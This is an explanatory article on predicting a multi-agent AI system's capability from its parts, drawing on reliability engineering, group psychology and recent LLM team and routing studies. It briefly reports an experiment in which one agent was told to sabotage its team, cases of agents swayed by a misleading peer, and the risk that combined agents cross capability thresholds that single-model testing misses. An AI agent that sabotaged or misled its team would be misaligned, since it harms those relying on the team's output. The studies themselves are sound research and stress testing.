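# How the abilities of AI agents combine into the capability of a system

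## Four ways to predict a system's ability from its parts

An agent system consists of one or more AI agents working on a task, their tools, the channels they communicate through, and the procedure that assigns the work and merges the results. The parts are usually easier to test than the whole, so people who build or regulate such systems often know how good each part is and have to infer how good the system will be. A combination rule is a function that predicts a system's ability from the abilities of its parts.

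Suppose a system has three components, which succeed with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Four simple rules give four predictions.

| Rule | Assumption | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest-member rule | The system performs as well as its best component | 0.9 |
| Coverage rule | The system succeeds if at least one component does; with independent failures, 1 − (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5) | 0.99 |
| Weakest-link rule | The system performs only as well as its worst necessary component | 0.5 |
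| Chained reliability | Every component has to succeed; with independent steps, 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.36 |

The components are the same in every row, yet the prediction ranges from about one in three to near certainty. Part of that spread arises because "succeed" means different things under different rules. Under the strongest-member and coverage rules, each component attempts the whole task and 0.9 is its chance of finishing alone, whereas under the weakest-link and chain rules, each component does one piece and 0.9 is its chance of getting that piece right. Choosing a rule therefore requires knowing whether the component scores measure success on the whole task or on one piece of it.

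### Agents, orchestrators and baselines

A present-day AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. On its own, the model has no lasting memory and cannot act on anything outside the conversation. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent as a model with memory, planning and tools, running in a loop. In each round, the agent takes in an observation, retrieves any relevant memories, reasons, makes a plan, chooses an action, carries it out through a tool such as a search engine, and stores the result for the next round.

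Systems use several agents because long tasks require different skills, and Qi and colleagues note that these skills interfere with each other inside one agent. They must share space in the instructions and in the limited text a model can consider at once, and their objectives can clash. For example, an agent told to finish code quickly is poorly suited to finding faults in it.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives a worked example in which agents produce a financial analysis report. Agent A assigns the search for news and company filings to Agent B. Agent C extracts revenue and income figures from the filings, Agent D runs code on those figures to find trends, and Agent A writes up the result. Agent A is the orchestrator, the agent or program that divides a task, assigns the pieces and merges the results. Agents B, C and D are components.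 A component is any part whose ability is measured separately, so it could also be a role, a skill or a single step.

If B, C and D succeed at their own jobs with the probabilities in the table (0.9, 0.8 and 0.5), the jobs are independent and A makes no mistakes, the report in this example comes out right 36% of the time. The fair comparison is with zero, because no agent in the example can produce the report alone. B's 90% is its success rate for finding filings only.

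That comparison is generally called the single-agent baseline, which is the score of one agent on the same task with comparable tools and computing budget. The budgets need to be comparable because a three-agent team that attempts the whole task three times uses about three times as much computing as one attempt. If the 0.9 component also gets three independent attempts, plus some way to recognise a success, it reaches 0.999, which beats the mixed team's 0.99. Someone who compared the team with a single attempt at 0.9 would wrongly attribute to teamwork a gain that came from repeated attempts.

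### What "capability" can mean

People use "capability" to mean at least three things. It can be the chance that a system succeeds at one task, the range of tasks it can do at all, or the quality of its output.

The strongest-member rule and chained reliability both predict the chance of success on a given task. The coverage rule is well suited to predicting range, meaning which tasks a system can do. If one agent can search the web and another can run code, the system can do both, but the rule doesn't predict how reliably. (The 0.99 in the table applies the same idea to a single task, where each component's "range" is the set of attempts it gets right.) The weakest-link rule is well suited to predicting quality. For example, a trend analysis is only as accurate as the figures it uses, however good the agent that analyses them.

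A system's range and its reliability on a particular task can move in opposite directions. Adding a fourth agent with a new skill widens the system's range. But if that agent becomes a compulsory step in the financial report and has a success rate of 0.8, the chance of a correct report drops from 0.36 to 0.288. Whether the extra agent makes the system more capable depends on which meaning of "capable" is used.

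The other complication is that the components' failures can overlap. If the three components fail on 10, 20 and 50 out of 100 jobs, the system's ability depends on how many of those jobs are the same.

| Where the failures fall | Jobs at least one component gets right | Jobs all three get right |
|---|---|---|
| On the same jobs as far as possible | 90 | 50 |
| Independently (on average) | 99 | 36 |
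| Never on the same job | 100 | 20 |

When components fail on the same hard jobs, coverage falls to the success rate of the strongest component, and the success rate of a chain rises to that of the weakest. So for success rates the four rules reduce to two, "any of them" and "all of them", each under two different assumptions about overlap. Errors are called correlated when components fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Correlated errors hurt a system that relies on one component to succeed where another fails, but they help a chain, because failures at several steps of the same job lose only that job.

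### Psychology, engineering and economics

The psychologist Ivan Steiner studied this problem in human groups before it arose for AI agents. He began with *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity* (Steiner, 1966), and psychologists still use the classification of group tasks from his 1972 book. *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) explains these classes in terms of group potential, which is estimated by measuring members separately and combining their results in the way the task demands. Actual groups often fall short of that potential because of what psychologists call process losses.

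In an additive task, a group's potential is the sum of what its members can do individually. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck imagine individuals who pull 100 kg on average and groups of four who pull 105 kg. Such a group outperforms the average individual but loses nearly three quarters of its 400 kg potential. The first table has no row for additive tasks because a probability cannot exceed 1, but agents' work can be additive when their output is a quantity, such as the number of distinct ideas.

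In a disjunctive task, such as problem solving, the group has to settle on one proposal, and its potential is that of its best member. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck use the coverage calculation to illustrate the effect of size with members who each have a 50% chance of solving the problem. Going from two members to three raises the chance that at least one solves it from 75% to 87.5%, while going from 20 to 21 adds less than one in two million. "Best member" can therefore mean the member with the best average (0.9 in the running example) or whichever member happens to be right this time (0.99). A group reaches 0.99 only if it can tell which proposal is right. Only some problems have what psychologists call a eureka effect, meaning that people recognise the correct solution as soon as they see it.

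A conjunctive task needs every member to succeed. The standard example is a party of climbers on one rope, which can also be read in two ways. If the question is how fast the party climbs, the slowest climber sets the pace, which is the weakest-link rule. If the question is whether everyone gets over a difficult overhang, each climber is one more chance to fail, and if the climbers are independent, the party's probability of success is the product of their individual probabilities. Larger groups do worse on either reading. But when the work can be divided, strong climbers can go ahead, fix ropes and help the weak ones over, so the party does better than its weakest member would alone. An orchestrator can get the same benefit by giving the hard pieces to the strong agents.

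Reliability engineers reached similar formulas by working on hardware. A handbook from the US Department of Defense traces what was probably the first reliability model to the German V-1 missile team of the Second World War. The *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* defines units as being in series if the failure of any one brings the system down. The system's reliability is then the probability that every unit works, which gives the 0.36. Units are in parallel if the system fails only when every unit fails, and the reliability is then 1 minus the probability of that joint failure, which gives the 0.99.

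"Series" and "parallel" describe how the failure of parts affects the system, not the order in which the parts work. Three agents working at the same time on three necessary pieces of a report are in series, because the report fails if any one of them fails.

Engineers also model cases in between. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page from the US standards institute, includes a model in which at least *r* of *n* identical components must work. If at least two of the three unequal components here must work and they fail independently, the same counting gives a reliability of 0.85, which is lower than that of the best component alone. NIST states that its series model assumes independence. That can be a fair approximation for mechanical parts, but it is more doubtful for agents, since several "different" agents may be copies of one language model with different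 instructions.

Economists use production functions to map quantities of inputs to a quantity of output. One standard form takes the minimum over inputs that firms must use in fixed proportions (a second steering wheel adds nothing to a car), another adds inputs that can replace one another, and a third multiplies inputs, each raised to some power. Michael Kremer's O-ring model is multiplicative, with output proportional to the product of the quality of all roles. Economists are mostly interested in substitution, meaning how much extra of one input makes up for a shortage of another, and the rules can usefully be ordered by how much substitution they allow.

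### The generalised mean

A single formula contains several of these rules. For component scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$, all positive, and an exponent $p$ other than zero, the generalised mean is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Raise each score to the power $p$, average, and undo the power. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, lists the special cases: $p = 1$ is the ordinary arithmetic mean, $p = -1$ the harmonic mean, and as $p$ approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product. As $p$ heads to minus infinity the result approaches the smallest score, and as it heads to plus infinity, the largest. The result never falls as $p$ rises. For 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5:

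| Exponent $p$ | Result |
|---|---|
| −∞ (minimum) | 0.500 |
| −10 | 0.557 |
| −1 (harmonic) | 0.688 |
| 0 (geometric) | 0.711 |
| 1 (arithmetic) | 0.733 |
| 10 | 0.828 |
| +∞ (maximum) | 0.900 |

The exponent determines how far a strong component can make up for a weak one. It can't at all when the system's ability is the minimum of its components' abilities, and when the system's ability is the maximum, the weaker components have no effect.

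The choice can matter a great deal when one score is very low. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied the formula to the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5 in ten cognitive domains. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI with the breadth of ability of a person.) The arithmetic mean was 58%, the geometric mean 16% and the harmonic mean 0%. GPT-5 scored zero in one domain, the storage of long-term memories, which would have made the geometric mean zero too if Fourati had not replaced zeros with a floor of one millionth. The 16% is largely a product of that floor, and a floor of one trillionth would give about 4%. Fourati's summary figure, 24%, is an average over all exponents from −1 to 1. This is a reasonable compromise for ranking models, but it is less useful for an agent system, because experiments can measure how far one agent can cover for another, which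 depends on the task and how the agents work together.

The table of exponents does not contain 0.36 or 0.99, and no exponent will produce them. Marichal gives two properties that people expect of any mean. It lies between the smallest and largest of its inputs, and when all inputs are equal it returns their common value. The product fails both, giving 0.36 where the smallest input is 0.5, and 0.729 for three components at 0.9. The formula for parallel units gives a result above the largest input instead, with 0.999 for the same three components.

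The cube root of 0.36 is 0.711, which is back in range, but it is the success rate that three equal steps would need to do as well as these three, not the probability of any actual outcome. It also doesn't show the number of steps. A fourth component at 0.711 would leave the geometric mean unchanged but cut the chance of finishing the chain from 0.36 to about 0.26. Any average of component scores is therefore the wrong tool for a chain or a set of backups, where the number of components matters as much as their quality.

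### Thresholds and single models

The choice of rule affects safety because of capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards, such as tighter limits on who may use a system. Developers usually test for these levels one model at a time, but the products people then build may combine many models, or many calls to the same one.

Suppose the threshold is a 95% success rate on some dangerous task, and the three components from the opening example have each attempted the whole task and scored 90%, 80% and 50%, all below the threshold. The strongest-member rule predicts a 90% success rate for the system, which is also below the threshold. The coverage rule predicts 99% from the same scores, provided that failures are independent and there is a reliable way to identify the successful attempt.

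Tomašev and colleagues note that most current safety and alignment methods assume a single powerful system. They take seriously an alternative they call patchwork AGI, in which general ability first appears in a group of agents that individually lack it. They add that this could happen suddenly, when somebody introduces an orchestrator that distributes tasks better. No model would have changed, so a developer who runs tests only when a new model arrives would have no reason to run one.

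## The system is as good as its strongest member

A developer who tests several models separately, and expects a team of them to do about as well as the best one, is using the strongest-member rule. For components with success rates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ on the whole task, the rule predicts

$$C = \max(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

This prediction doesn't require the team to produce anything that its members couldn't produce alone, but it does depend on three conditions. At least one member must have the right answer, the team must be able to identify that member, and the team must adopt that member's answer. If one agent has the answer and three others outvote it, the team does worse than that agent would have done alone.

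If three agents answer the same ten questions, the "best member" can mean the agent with the highest average score or whichever agent is right on a given question.

| Agent | Questions answered correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 7 | 70% |
| B | 1 to 5, and 8 | 60% |
| C | 1 to 4, and 9 | 50% |

A is the best member on average, with 70%. But a team that always adopted a correct answer when any member had one would score 90%, missing only question 10. That 90% is the at-least-one-correct bound. Let $s_{iq}$ be 1 if agent $i$ answers question $q$ correctly and 0 if not, with $Q$ questions in total. Then

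$$\max_i \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q} s_{iq} \;\le\; \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q} \max_i s_{iq}$$

The left side is the score of the member that is best on average, and the right side is the at-least-one-correct bound. They are equal only if one agent is right whenever any agent is. A team needs to know its members' track records to reach the left side, but to reach the right side it must know which agent to trust on each question, such as B on question 8. That usually requires judging the answers themselves. A vote that requires two of the three agents to agree scores only 50% here, which is worse than the average member.

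Psychologists say a group achieves weak synergy if it does better than its average member and strong synergy if it matches or beats its best member.

### Four models, four rounds of discussion

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El et al., 2026) tested whether teams of language models achieve strong synergy when nobody assigns them roles. Each team had four models, which first answered alone. They then shared their answers in random order and discussed them for four rounds, and each model could read everything said so far. Finally, each model gave a new answer, and the majority answer counted as the team's. In some runs, the experimenters told the team which member was the expert.

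The teams answered 100 problems from each of five public tests. MMLU Pro has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, SimpleQA has short factual questions, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has very hard questions from specialists, and MATH-500 has competition mathematics. Pappu and colleagues deliberately mixed strong and weak models. On HLE, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 29% alone, while its three teammates scored between 12.5% and 15%.

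| Benchmark | Average member | Vote without discussion | Team, not told | Team, told | Best individual | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 77.3% | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.3% | 73.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 44.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| HLE (text only) | 17.6% | 14.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
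| MATH-500 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

The paper's headline result is that teams underperform their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%. Those percentages measure how far teams that didn't know who the expert was fell below the at-least-one-correct bound. On HLE, the shortfall is (47.5 − 28) / 47.5 = 41.1%. The paper's conclusion gives the same range for teams that did know, but the figures in the table give 3.7% to 24.2%.

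A single model used for the whole test is a much easier standard, and the undirected teams nearly met it. They fell short by half a point on MMLU Pro, two points on GPQA Diamond, and one point each on SimpleQA and HLE. With 100 problems, a score of 76% has a standard error of about four points, so these differences are too small to mean much. The strongest-member rule therefore predicted the team's score quite well on four of the five benchmarks, if "strongest" means best on average.

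Much of the system's performance seems to come from discussion. On HLE, a vote without discussion scored 14%, below the average member's score, because three weak models could outvote GPT-5. With discussion, the score doubled to 28%.

MATH-500 is the exception. The team scored 63%, while its best member, GPT-4o-mini, scored 73.5% alone. Two of the other members scored below 40% alone. The procedure also mattered, as Pappu and colleagues found when they tried a debate format, in which agents read each other's answers and revise their own, and an "opt-out" format, in which agents may stay silent. Teams that weren't told which member was the expert scored 70% and 71% with these formats, which closed most of the gap.

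Teams that knew who the expert was beat the best individual on four of the five benchmarks. The comparison is unfair, however, because the experimenters picked the expert separately for each question by checking which models had answered it correctly, and nobody running such a team in practice would have the answer key. If several models had answered correctly, they chose one at random, and if none had, they named the model with the best overall score. They also used an automatic optimiser to improve the instructions, and in one of the resulting versions the agents read that the expert's initial answer "is known to be correct". Surprisingly, teams with this much help still missed the at-least-one-correct bound.

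This bound can overstate what a team could achieve, because it counts a question as solved if any agent answers it correctly, even by luck. On a test with four options per question, such as GPQA Diamond, four agents guessing independently and at random would produce at least one correct answer on 68% of questions (1 − 0.75⁴), but discussion could not reveal which guesses were correct. Lucky guesses probably explain some of the gap between team scores and the bound on multiple-choice tests, and that part of the gap is weak evidence of how well a team uses real expertise.

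### Finding the expert and using the expert

A team can score below its expert because it doesn't know who the expert is, or because it knows but doesn't follow the expert's answer. Pappu and colleagues separate these causes by comparing three scores: the team's score, the team's score when it is told who the expert is, and the expert's own score. The difference between the first two is the identification gap, and the difference between the last two is the leveraging gap.

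The experimenters measured both on three exercises from research on human teams. In NASA Moon Survival and Lost at Sea, the team ranks 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing or a yacht fire. In Student Body President, it ranks four candidates, and the information everyone shares points to the wrong ranking. They created an expert by giving one agent the specialists' reasoning or the hidden facts. A team's error is the sum of the distances between each item's position in the team's ranking and its correct position.

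| Task | One expert alone | Team with one expert, not told | Team with one expert, told | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

A random ranking of 15 items has an average error of about 75, so these teams did much better than chance. But the Student Body President teams did worse than chance until they learned who the expert was, since a random ranking of four candidates has an average error of 5.

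On the two survival tasks, naming the expert barely helped, although the instructions told agents to start from the expert's ranking and avoid averaging. When all four agents had the expert information, the team did about as well as one expert alone (last column), which rules out the simplest explanation, that discussion just adds noise.

Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams fall short mainly because they fail to use expertise, and less because they fail to find it. The survival tasks support this, but the benchmarks mostly don't. Telling teams who the expert was raised their scores by 7 points on GPQA Diamond, 9 on SimpleQA and 12 on MATH-500, which left them 5.8, 2.3 and 4 points below the bound. On those three tests, failing to find the expert accounted for more of the shortfall than failing to use the expertise. On HLE and MMLU Pro, failing to use it accounted for more.

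The difference may exist because rankings make it easy to compromise. A team can move an item from tenth place to eighth, but it can't choose an answer halfway between options B and C. In one transcript from the moon task, the expert refused to move a portable heating unit up the list, explaining that spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent acknowledged the point and proposed eighth place as a compromise.

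To see how common this was, Pappu and colleagues used a Gemini model to label the turns in about 30 conversations per task, and two people checked a sample of 50 conversations. On the moon task, teams whose non-experts proposed more compromises fell further behind their expert (a correlation of 0.55), and teams whose non-experts deferred more came closer (−0.44). Both correlations were stronger on Student Body President (0.69 and −0.68). Lost at Sea had no significant correlations, even though its teams fell well short of their experts, so these results don't establish compromise as the explanation for all three tasks.

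On the moon task, the optimiser changed the instructions to describe copying the expert's ranking exactly as the safest strategy, and the team's error fell from 23.2 to 16.8. The expert alone had an error of 13.6. This suggests that instructions can remove much of the loss, but mainly by getting the other agents to stop contributing.

The researchers suggest that the habit of compromise comes from training that makes models helpful and agreeable. Testing this would require comparing such models with versions from before that training, which they didn't do. The psychology tasks also used only Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two cheap models from 2024, with 30 runs per condition. More recent or more capable models might be better at deferring to the strongest member, or they might argue more persuasively for their mistakes.

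The experiments also covered distributed expertise, where each agent has a different part of the expert information. The "best individual" in this comparison was an agent with all the information, not a member of the team, and no member had enough information to get the answer alone. On Student Body President, a team that knew who held which information had an error 17% above the fully informed agent's, with a standard error of 18 percentage points, so the difference was not statistically significant.

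### Larger teams and saboteurs

Pappu and colleagues found that the gap between the team and its expert widened as teams grew from two to four to eight agents. The correlations between team size and this gap ranged from 0.32 to 0.59 across the three psychology tasks, and all were statistically significant.

Averaging would produce this result. If a team weights everyone equally, a single expert has half the influence in a team of two and an eighth in a team of eight. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of a falling share of experts. The results from the four-expert teams suggest that a team wouldn't get worse if it grew by adding equally good members.

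Averaging also dilutes bad advice. In another test, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, but the teams' results hardly changed. They suggest that the same tendency to compromise both wastes expertise and protects against saboteurs. However, they ran only three trials per condition, and no other agent in those trials had expert information that the saboteur could have undermined.

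A system's resistance to sabotage may depend on the saboteur being no more persuasive than its teammates. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) includes cases in which an agent sided with one misleading peer against a correct majority, once when that peer was a more capable model and once when it wrote at greater length. These are individual transcripts, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

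### Human groups

Pappu and colleagues contrast their AI teams with human groups, which they say reliably match their expert's performance once the members know who the expert is. They base this on earlier work, including Yetton and Bottger's 1982 test of a "best-member strategy" and a 2002 study by Bonner, Baumann and Dalal. They didn't test people themselves.

In other human studies, group performance ranges from slightly worse than the best individual's to better. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, gave rule-finding problems to groups of four and to sets of four people working alone. The groups were only as good as the second-best individual at recognising correct hypotheses, but they were as good as the best at rejecting implausible ones.

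In *Expertise in Group Problem-Solving*, Bonner (2000) found that groups of three matched the best of three individuals on a code-breaking puzzle called Letters to Numbers. The best member had about twice the influence of each of the others, or half of the total. The groups judged their members' expertise well without feedback on past performance, and feedback didn't improve their judgement. By comparison, an expert in a team of four models starts with a quarter of the votes and has to persuade the other models to get the rest.

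Groups have also beaten the best individual on letters-to-numbers problems, in which each of ten letters stands for a number. On each trial, the solvers propose an equation in letters, see the answer in letters, guess part of the code and learn whether the guess is right. Laughlin, Bonner and Miner reported in 2002 that groups outperformed their most capable members, a result that *Effort and Performance* calls an "assembly bonus effect". A follow-up, *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), found that groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three, and pairs did worse than groups of three.

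The puzzle suits groups unusually well, for two reasons that don't apply to survival rankings. It has many steps, so one person can supply the equation and another can spot what the result implies. Each guess also gets immediate feedback, so members don't have to decide whom to believe.

People don't always defer to the better judge, either. Big Think's *To Protect Team Cohesion, We Treat All Opinions Equally* describes experiments in which pairs had to agree on where a target was. Over 256 trials, the less accurate partner overrated their own view and the more accurate one underrated theirs, even with cash rewards for accuracy. This "equality bias" resembles the compromises in the model transcripts. Language models learn from human writing, so they could have picked up the habit there rather than from training that makes them agreeable.

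The human and machine results are also hard to compare directly. The human studies of the letters puzzle compare a group with the person who did best over the whole task. The 6.3% to 41.1% figures compare a team with whichever model was right on each question, which is a much higher standard. By the standard of the human studies, the model teams come close to strong synergy on four of the five benchmarks. The contrast is clearer on the survival tasks, where the model teams had an obvious expert and still fell well short of its performance.

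### Mixed teams in other experiments

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) reports the closest independent comparison. Three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were put in a chat room and asked to reach a consensus. The tasks were to estimate the number of disks in a jar, judge 100 research papers, detect sabotage by an AI agent and forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup. On all four tasks, the consensus was more accurate than the average of the models' initial answers, but on three of them the best single model was more accurate than the consensus.

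The best model differed from task to task. Google's was best at the jars and the football, and Anthropic's was best at judging papers. At detecting sabotage, Anthropic's lead over the group was too small to be statistically reliable, and Google's model was the worst of the three. A developer who chose a model by its results on jars would therefore have picked the weakest one for sabotage. A mixed team is somewhat less accurate than its best member, but nobody has to know in advance which member that is. Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion in the two tasks where the researchers tried it.

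*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, another 2026 paper, offers a possible reason why discussion sometimes fails to help.

In that paper's model, agents sometimes keep quiet when they disagree. An agent that has the right answer but doesn't defend it doesn't help the team. Discussion improves the team's answer when such silence is rare, but the benefit shrinks as silence becomes more common and disappears above a critical rate.

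Two other papers report teams that beat their best member. In *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), pairs of models debated how to turn business problems into mathematical optimisation problems. On one test set, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63% alone and GPT-4o scored 51%, while the pair scored 83%. If the two models failed independently, at least one would be right on about 82% of the problems, so choosing between their answers could explain the pair's score only if the choice were always correct. The system also had a memory, which may account for part of the gain.

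In *Collective Intelligence with Foundation Models* (2026), a consensus of different models beat all three of its individual solvers. The solvers ran without the team's aggregation and critique framework, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of having several models. The choice of baseline matters. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited nine studies and found that multi-agent systems usually trail repeated sampling or other baselines with a comparable budget.

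### Floor, ceiling or neither

A team that can always fall back on its best member can at least match that member's average score. An orchestrator that sends every question to the model with the best record will score what that model scores, and it can do better if it overrides the model only on good evidence. A team that discusses freely and then votes can score below its best member, as the MATH-500 teams did.

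A team that only chooses among its members' initial answers can score higher on average than its best member, because it can follow different members on different questions. Its score can't exceed the share of questions that at least one member answers correctly.

Neither limit holds when a team can produce an answer that no member had. Suppose a jar holds 300 disks and two agents estimate 250 and 360. Their average, 305, is closer than either estimate. If a third agent guesses 700, the average rises to about 437, which is worse than either original estimate. Averaging can therefore make a team better or worse than its best member, depending on whether the members' errors cancel out.

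The strongest-member rule is least accurate when a team divides the labour. Every member of the financial-report team scores zero on the whole task, so the rule predicts a success rate of zero, but the team succeeds 36% of the time.

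## The system can do whatever any member can do

An agent that scores lower than its teammates overall may still do some tasks that they can't. The strongest-member rule ignores those tasks, and the coverage rule counts them. If $T_i$ is the set of tasks that agent $i$ can do, the coverage rule predicts that the system can do every task in the union

$$T = T_1 \cup T_2 \cup \dots \cup T_n$$

The best agent can change from task to task, so the team needs some way of finding out who it is this time.

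Suppose two agents each solve 60 of 100 tasks. If they solve the same 60, the union of the tasks they solve is 60. If they overlap as little as possible, they share 20 tasks and the union is 100. If their successes are independent, both solve 36 tasks, each solves another 24 that the other can't, and neither solves the remaining 16, so the union is 84.

The system solves 84 only if each of the 48 tasks that just one agent can solve goes to that agent. Suppose a router, which is an orchestrator that only chooses who gets each task, picks the right agent on 80% of those 48. The system then solves 36 + 0.8 × 48, or about 74 tasks. A router that flips a coin solves 36 + 24 = 60, no better than either agent alone. More generally, if each agent solves $a$ tasks, the union contains $u$, and the router is right on a fraction $r$ of the tasks that only one agent can solve, then

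$$\text{tasks solved} = a + (2r - 1)(u - a)$$

A router that is right 80% of the time therefore gets only 60% of the available gain.

Routing is less likely to improve on the better agent when the agents are unequal. Suppose agent A solves 80 tasks and agent B solves 50, again independently. Both solve 40, only A solves another 40, and only B solves another 10, so the union is 90. A router that picks the right agent on 80% of the 50 tasks that only one agent solves gets 40 + 40 = 80 in total, which is what A solves without a router.

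### The size of the union in practice

Several benchmarks report how many tasks at least one agent solved. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) ran three coding agents on 500 real software issues. *RepoRescue* (2026) ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with four models on compatibility problems in 193 code repositories. *LLVM-Bench* (2026) tested models on faults in a compiler, and *ScienceIDE* (2026) tested fifteen agents on scientific code. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on multiple-choice questions.

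| Tasks | Best single agent or model | Union |
|---|---|---|
| Software issues | 53.0% | 67.0% |
| Code repositories | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| Compiler faults | 4.0% | 17.0% |
| Scientific code | 67.1% | 84.7% |
| Colombian law | 90.5% | 98.4% |

The unions are clearly larger than the best member's score, but they can be much smaller than they would be if the agents succeeded independently. In the software study, two of the three agents ran on the same language model. They solved 265 and 245 issues, with 205 in common, whereas independent agents would have shared about 130. The third agent, which had a different design, solved 30 issues that neither of the others did, bringing the union to 335. Three independent agents with the same scores would have solved about 441.

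The compiler faults show the largest relative gain, with a union four times the best model's score. When success rates are low, few successes can overlap. If two independent agents each succeed 4% of the time, at least one succeeds 7.8% of the time, which is nearly double. Two agents at 90% can improve on that by at most a ninth, to 100%.

Some of the gain probably comes from having more attempts. The scientific-code union counts one attempt by each of fifteen agents. The best agent, Fable, solved 57 of the 85 tasks, and all fifteen together solved 72. Fable might have solved some of the 15 tasks that only other agents solved if it had been given a second or third try.

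### Different models, same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of over 350 models. On one leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against a third by chance. On another, with more options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same developer or of similar size agreed more. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for those factors, so replacing a team's members with better ones may reduce its diversity. In the newer test of Colombian law, the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

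These percentages describe how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail, whereas the union depends on how often every model fails on the same question. Shared wrong answers matter when the system tries to tell right answers from wrong ones, because an error that many agents make looks like a well-supported answer. A majority vote of the fifteen models on Colombian law scored 84.3%, below the best model, although at least one model was right on nearly every question.

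Knowing how often each pair of agents fails together isn't enough to determine the union, the set of tasks that at least one agent can do. Suppose three agents each fail on 50 of 100 tasks, and each pair fails together on 25, as expected if their failures were independent. All three could fail together on anywhere from 0 to 25 tasks, so the union could contain anywhere from 75 to 100 tasks.

| Tasks | Who fails in case 1 | Who fails in case 2 |
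|---|---|---|
| 1 to 25 | Nobody | A |
| 26 to 50 | A and B | B |
| 51 to 75 | A and C | C |
| 76 to 100 | B and C | A, B and C |

The union is 100 in the first case and 75 in the second. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general result and measures how much it matters in practice. The union is a fraction $1 - \beta$ of the questions, where $\beta$ is the share on which every member fails. Chen tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17, which gives a $\beta$ of 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could be between 3% and 8%, but even 3% is above the prediction.

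Sometimes every model misses a question because the question is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong, and some of the agreement came from flawed questions. Multiple-choice tests can also hide failures that all models share. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions in free-response form, the share that every model missed rose to 12.7%, presumably because there were fewer lucky guesses.

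*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if errors are equally correlated between all pairs of models, even the best way of combining their answers leaves some error, however many models take part. Under the same assumptions, the union approaches 100% as models are added, as long as the correlation is not perfect, because each new model has some chance of being right on any question. With enough models, at least one almost certainly gives the right answer, but the answers together don't contain enough information to identify it reliably.

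Similarly, averaging numerical estimates from several models can't remove an error that all the models share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that different small models err on the same questions in the same direction. The correlation between their average errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme items counted for less.

### Choosing an agent before it tries

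In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well real routers do, testing 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best method on each benchmark scored between 10.6 and 29.4 percentage points below the union. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. One of the simplest methods, which looks up similar past questions and picks the model that did well on them, was always among the top two.

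Lu and colleagues think the routers mostly learn which models are good overall. That is enough for easy questions, which most models get right anyway. On hard questions, the one model with the right answer is often not a generally strong one, and it is hard to tell which model it will be from the question's wording. On their own benchmark, 14% of the questions accounted for about 65% of the shortfall. To check whether lucky answers had inflated the union, they sampled each model ten times and counted the majority result. The union fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. Ten times as much training data, together with larger or retrained text encoders, raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

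*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports averages that support this explanation. The best single model scored 68.0%, the best router 71.9% and the union 91.6%. Choosing the best model for each dataset in hindsight would have given a score of 73.1%. The best router therefore did almost as well as it could have by matching models to kinds of question alone. Nearly all of the remaining gap to the union came from differences in which model could answer individual questions of the same kind.

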